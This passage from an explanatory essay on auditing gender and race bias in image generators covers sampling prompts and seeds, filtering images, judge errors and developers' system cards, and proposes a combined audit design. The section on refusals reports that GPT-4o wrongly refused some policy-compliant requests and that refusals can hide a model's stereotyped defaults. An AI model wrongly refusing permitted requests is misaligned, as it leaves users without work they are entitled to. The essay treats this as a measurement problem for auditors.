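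Two open models, Flux.1 dev and Stable Diffusion XL, produced neutral images about 94% of the time. Park, Min and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' failure to follow the scenarios.

Comics and storyboards also contained stereotypes that the three labels don't capture. In one scenario, either a truck driver or an optometrist is no help with a church fundraiser. When the truck driver was the unhelpful one, the images showed confusion or incompetence, but when it was the optometrist, the excuse was a busy schedule. The second version counts as counter-biased, even though it treats the optometrist more kindly. An automatic judge would be unreliable even for the basic labels, since Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with the human labels for only 69.5% of the commercial models' images.

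## Sample sizes, image filtering and combined designs

An auditor with a budget of 2,000 images per model can run a few prompts many times each or many prompts a few times each. Auditors with a list of ten occupations will tend to do the first, and those with 200 scenes written by a language model will tend to do the second. Both audits use the same number of images, but they are good at measuring different things.

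### Variation between prompts and between seeds

An average over prompts is uncertain for two reasons. Other prompts would have had other defaults, and other seeds would have given different images for the same prompts. Let s_p² be the variance of the true share of men from one prompt to another. Let s_w² be the average variance of single images within a prompt, counting an image as 1 if it shows a man and 0 if it doesn't. With P prompts and N images for each,

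variance of the average = s_p²/P + s_w²/(PN)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose s_w² is 0.16 and s_p² is 0.09, so that prompts typically differ from the average by 30 percentage points. The table shows four ways to divide the 2,000 images.

| Prompts | Images per prompt | Standard error of the average | Standard error for one prompt near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 9.5 points | 3.5 points |
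| 50 | 40 | 4.3 points | 7.9 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2.3 points | 16 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 points | 50 points |

With ten prompts, the first term is 0.009 and the second is 0.00008, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. Generating another million images from the same ten prompts would barely reduce that uncertainty. An auditor who treated the 2,000 images as independent would report an error of 1.1 points, less than an eighth of the correct figure.

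The last column matters when an audit reports a separate figure for each occupation. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) compared neutral prompts, such as "A CEO in an office", with prompts that also asked for diversity. They generated ten images per prompt for five occupations on five models, and did not test for significance. On Grok-2, the share of women among CEOs rose from 0% to 100%, a change far too large to be chance. For teachers on DALL-E 3, it fell from 70% to 60%, a difference of one image. When all ten images show women, the true share of men could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), so some of the results that Raza and colleagues describe as all-female may be less extreme than they look.

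The best split also depends on the prompt source, because s_p² varies between sources. If a list contains only strongly stereotyped occupations, with 95% men in the images for half of the occupations and 5% for the rest, s_p² is about 0.20 and the number of prompts matters even more. If a model draws 80% men whatever the prompt, s_p² is zero and only the total number of images matters. An auditor can estimate s_p² from a small pilot, but has to subtract the seed noise from the variance of the measured shares. With ten images per prompt and an s_p² of 0.09, that variance would be about 0.09 + 0.16/10, or 0.106.

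Using few images per prompt also inflates scores that measure distance from balance. Chance errors in opposite directions cancel out in a plain average, but not in an average of distances, because a distance is never negative. With ten images per prompt, a perfectly balanced model would appear to be 12 points from balance on average. With 200 images, it would appear to be about 3 points away. Two audits can therefore report different distances for the same model just because one used more images per prompt.

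Counts of one-sided prompts have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator built into GPT-4o, reports the share of prompts that give more than one gender over 20 attempts. If a prompt produces women 5% of the time, the chance of getting at least one woman is 64% with 20 images and 99% with 100. These figures are comparable between audits only if the audits used the same number of images per prompt.

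### What the prompts are a sample of

The term s_p²/P is meaningful only if the prompts are a random sample from a defined population, which a hand-picked template list is not. An auditor who chose nurses, mechanics and CEOs because they are well-known stereotypes can't calculate how much the average would change with ten other occupations.

The auditor can still report the average for those ten prompts. Its standard error is then √(0.16/2,000), or 0.9 percentage points, because the prompts are treated as fixed rather than as a random sample. But the auditor would be wrong to report that small error and then describe the result as the model's bias in general.

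Some populations are easy to define. Girrbach and colleagues used a complete official list of occupations, so they didn't need to sample. An auditor can also draw at random from a caption dataset or a log of user requests. If the auditor fixes the instruction and the temperature, prompts from a language model are also a random sample, but only of what that model writes. A large sample then gives a precise average for a population that may not be of interest. In *Amazon Nova Canvas*, a service card for Amazon's image generator, AWS advises customers to measure the generator's effectiveness on inputs that represent their own use. The advice concerns performance in general, but it is just as sensible for bias.

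Rewording a prompt also adds less precision than writing an unrelated one. Suppose an auditor writes ten wordings for each of 20 occupations, and that 0.08 of the 0.09 variance between prompts comes from differences between occupations and 0.01 from wording. With ten images per prompt, the standard error is √(0.08/20 + 0.01/200 + 0.16/2,000), or 6.4 points, compared with 2.3 points for 200 unrelated prompts.

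A bootstrap handles most of this without the formula. The auditor draws P prompts at random from the list, allowing repeats, then redraws each prompt's images the same way and recalculates the average. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. Redrawing both prompts and images makes the interval slightly too wide, but redrawing only the images would bring back the 0.9-point error. If the list has several wordings for each occupation, the auditor should draw whole occupations instead of single prompts. To compare two models, the auditor should use the same drawn prompts for both in each round, since much of the variation between prompts then cancels.

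### Images that drop out

These calculations assume that every image gets a label. A portrait template almost always produces one clear face, but a prompt for a street market may produce a crowd, a distant figure or nobody. Auditors often discard such images. Girrbach and colleagues did so and lost far more activities than occupations.

Discarding unusable images changes how much each prompt counts. In an invented example, half the prompts ask for portraits, which show 80% men, and half ask for scenes, which show 40% men, so the average is 60%. If 95% of the portraits but only 50% of the scenes are usable, pooling the remaining images gives 66% men, although the model has not changed. Averaging by prompt restores the 60%, but if the auditor also drops prompts with too few usable images, and this removes all the scene prompts, the result is 80%.

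Averaging by prompt doesn't help if the filter removes one gender more often than the other within the same prompt. If b is the true share of men, and the filter keeps a fraction k_m of the images of men and k_f of the images of women, then

measured share = b·k_m / (b·k_m + (1 − b)·k_f)

Wu and colleagues found that changing "person" to "woman" in a caption added more children to the generated images. A rule that keeps only images of one person could therefore discard more images of women than of men. If half the images show men and half show women, and the rule keeps 90% of the images of men and 60% of the images of women, men make up 60% of the images that remain. Cropping each image to its main figure and labelling that figure would avoid some of this loss, but the auditor would have to decide who the main figure is.

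Dropping rare labels also filters the images. Raza and colleagues calculated racial shares only among people labelled Asian, Black or White, because other groups were too rare to analyse. On Flux.1 dev, the diversity prompt for teachers gave 43% Asian, 43% Black and 14% White people. With at most ten images, those percentages must be three, three and one out of seven. The neutral prompt gave 30%, 10% and 60%, which is consistent with counting all ten images. The diversity prompt probably also produced some Hispanic or Middle Eastern teachers, whom the calculation left out of the diversity comparison.

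An auditor who can't label the people in the discarded images can still calculate how much those images could change the result. If the filter removed 20% of the images that show a person, and 70% of the remaining ones show men, the true share of men is between 56% (if none of the removed images show men) and 76% (if all of them do).

### Refusals

Commercial systems also refuse some requests, and the refusal rate depends heavily on where the prompts come from. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image safeguards with prompts from outside testers, synthetic conversations, and prompts that reflect real-world use. The system wrongly refused 14.4% of the policy-compliant requests from the testers, 17.0% of the synthetic ones and 0.7% of the realistic ones. The first two sets were adversarial, and none of the three was a bias test. Still, an auditor whose language model writes prompts about crime or poverty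 can expect to lose more of them to refusals than one who asks for pictures of plumbers. Dai and colleagues saw one model refuse far more often when the prompt concerned race.

If a model refuses the prompts on which it would have stereotyped most, its measured bias falls. That may be a good outcome for users, but it doesn't mean the model's defaults are fairer. To compare two models, an auditor can calculate the result once for all prompts and once for those that both models answered.

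Audit results can also depend on when a system blocks a request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes one check on the request before generation and another on the finished image before the user sees it. The first check blocks a prompt whatever the picture would have shown, but the second depends on the picture and so can skew the set of images an audit collects. If the second check blocked images of women in swimwear more often than images of men in swimwear, a neutral prompt about a beach would seem to produce a higher share of men than it did.

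A system can also draw something else instead of refusing. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that OpenAI trained to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. On adversarial prompts, 6.7% of the images from this mode violated OpenAI's policies, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. An auditor would count an image made from a changed request as an answer to the original prompt. Neutral prompts about ordinary people should seldom trigger this change, but prompts built from recorded stereotypes might.

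Auditors should report four numbers for each prompt source: images requested, images returned, images with a visible person, and images with a usable label. OpenAI rescaled the shares in its own bias tests to 100% because some prompts to DALL-E 3 never produced an image, though the gender shares for groups on DALL-E 3 still add up to 96%. Rescaling is reasonable if the missing images would have resembled the others, but nobody can check that.

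### Judges that rely on clothing and setting

Richer prompts also make it harder to label the people who remain. When a face is small or turned away, an image judge may infer gender from a hard hat, an apron or the room, so its errors follow the stereotype that the audit is meant to measure.

Suppose 60% of the people a model draws are men, both on building sites and in kitchens, and one figure in five has no clear face. If the judge labels all the unclear figures on building sites as men and all those in kitchens as women, the measured share of men will be 68% on building sites and 48% in kitchens. The judge's labels cause the whole 20-point gap, but because a portrait template would show no gap, the auditor might conclude that realistic scenes reveal a bias that templates miss.

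*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) presents HEIM, a benchmark that labels gender with CLIP, a model that compares images with text. CLIP processes the whole image, so clothing and background can affect the label. HEIM measures skin tone from the pixels that show skin, and a wide scene has fewer of these than a portrait.

People also use clothing to judge gender, and a figure in a generated image has no gender apart from how it looks. Clothing is therefore a legitimate cue if the aim is to know what viewers will perceive, but the judge may be more confident than viewers would be. An auditor can check for this by allowing the answer "cannot tell", relabelling some images with the background hidden, and comparing the judge with people separately for each prompt source, since a single agreement rate over all images could be high because most of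 them are portraits.

### Developers' own bias tests

Developers publish model cards or system cards, which describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. Of the cards from OpenAI and Google discussed here, only the 2025 addendum for GPT-4o gives both example prompts and results for demographic bias. OpenAI used short neutral prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a happy person" for individuals and "generate an image of three construction workers" for groups.

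| Prompts | Model | Men | White people | Prompts with more than one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | DALL-E 3 | 86% | 90% | 35% |
| Individuals | GPT-4o | 79% | 67% | 46% |
| Groups | DALL-E 3 | 61% | 81% | 95% |
| Groups | GPT-4o | 56% | 64% | 100% |

GPT-4o was more balanced than DALL-E 3 on every measure in the table, but gender balance depended more on the kind of prompt than on the model. GPT-4o would look nearly balanced in an audit that used only group prompts, yet it drew only one gender for more than half of the individual prompts. The last column may favour group prompts simply because each image shows more people, but that can't explain the lower share of men.

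OpenAI also tested prompts that imply particular demographics without naming them, such as "The founding fathers". The images matched expectations 97% of the time on GPT-4o and 92% on DALL-E 3. These prompts are a useful complement to the neutral ones, because a system that diversified every picture would do well on the neutral prompts but badly on these.

Later cards report less bias testing. OpenAI's 2026 cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 report safety tests but no test of demographic bias. OpenAI has since published a card for version 2.6, and its *Deployment safety* page lists the card's subjects as capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that specialised teams evaluated representation, but it gives neither prompts nor results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*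 (2026) describe no demographic test. Developers may run such tests without publishing them.

Both Gemini cards describe prompt sets based on popular uses of earlier models. Google DeepMind used these sets to check that quality had not dropped. OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-4o also included realistic prompts. Either company could reuse its prompts in a bias test.

### Several prompt sources in one audit

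In HEIM, an early benchmark with several prompt sources, Lee and colleagues ran 26 models on 62 sets of prompts, including templates about occupations, captions from COCO and real user prompts, but they used each source for a different purpose. They used the templates to measure gender and skin-tone bias. They used pairs of captions, such as one about a man serving hot dogs and one about a woman doing the same, to test whether images matched the text equally well for both. They tested for inappropriate images with user prompts likely to produce them. HEIM therefore can't show whether a default found with templates also appears with captions.

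To find that out, an auditor has to measure the same attribute for the same subjects with every source. The evidence on wording, context and subject choice suggests a design like the one in the table below, which uses invented prompts.

| Prompt source | Prompt for "plumber" | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Template | "a photo of a plumber" | |
| Template with context | "a photo of a plumber waiting at a bus stop" | Adds a place and an activity |
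| Scene by a language model | "A plumber leans on a wet railing at a bus stop, toolbag at their feet, as the rain eases" | Adds details that the language model chose |
| Matched caption | "plumber waits for a bus outside a hardware shop" | Replaces the language model's wording with a person's |

Every subject appears in all four rows, so the choice of subjects can't cause a difference between sources. An auditor can also have the language model write a separate, unrestricted list to see which subjects it produces. Captions will be the hardest to find because many subjects have few neutral ones. Recorded user requests, where available, could form a fifth row.

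The shared list also makes the comparison more precise. An audit with 100 subjects, two prompts per source for each subject and ten images per prompt needs 8,000 images per model. With the variances from the earlier example of reworded prompts (0.08 between subjects, 0.01 between wordings and 0.16 between images), the standard error of the difference between two sources is 1.6 points. It would be 4.3 points if each source had its own 100 subjects.

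The auditor should keep the models, seeds, filter and judge the same throughout. Many commercial services don't let users set the seed, and developers may update a model during the audit. If the auditor sends the prompts from all the sources in random order, an update will affect each source about equally.

Auditors should report the results for each source separately. An overall average would need weights, and they have no basis for choosing them. A large difference between two sources' results is itself a finding, because it shows which addition to the prompt changed the images.

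Several published audits contain parts of this design, but none of them combined all four sources. COMPBIAS uses the same occupations in short prompts and in long descriptions written by a language model, Kolli and colleagues varied the setting, and Seshadri and colleagues compared templates with training captions. The test by Dai and colleagues, who put each subject in a template and in two scenes, is probably the closest match for the comparison between templates and scenes.

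Prompts from an automated search belong in a separate part of the audit, outside any estimate of how common the bias is. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its safety tests, warning that results on deliberately difficult prompts don't reflect those from a general sample of user requests.

The auditor should publish the prompts, the instructions that produced them, the language model's name, version and temperature, the prompts that the filters removed, and the labels for individual images. Readers can then use the labels to recalculate the result with different weights, or a different rule for discarding images, without generating anything new.
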